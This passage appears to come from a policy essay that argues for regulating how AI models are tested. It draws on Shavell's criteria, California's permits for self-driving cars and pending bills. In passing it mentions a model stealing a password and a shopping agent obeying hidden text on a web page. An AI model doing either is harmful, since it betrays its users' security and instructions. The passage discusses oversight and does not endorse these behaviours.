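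Regulating the testing of models also does fairly well on Shavell's knowledge criterion, because an inspector can find out whether a computer is connected to the internet much more easily than whether a model will ever steal a password. Shavell also finds that a uniform standard works best when firms pose similar risks, and a handful of leading developers run similar tests on similar models. California already requires a permit to test self-driving cars and a separate one to offer them to the public. Two of the bills before Congress would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

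The main objection is that developers discover dangers by testing, so a rule that makes testing slow or expensive could leave more dangers undiscovered. The duties should therefore depend on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are on. For example, a student should not need permission to check whether a shopping agent obeys hidden text on a web page.
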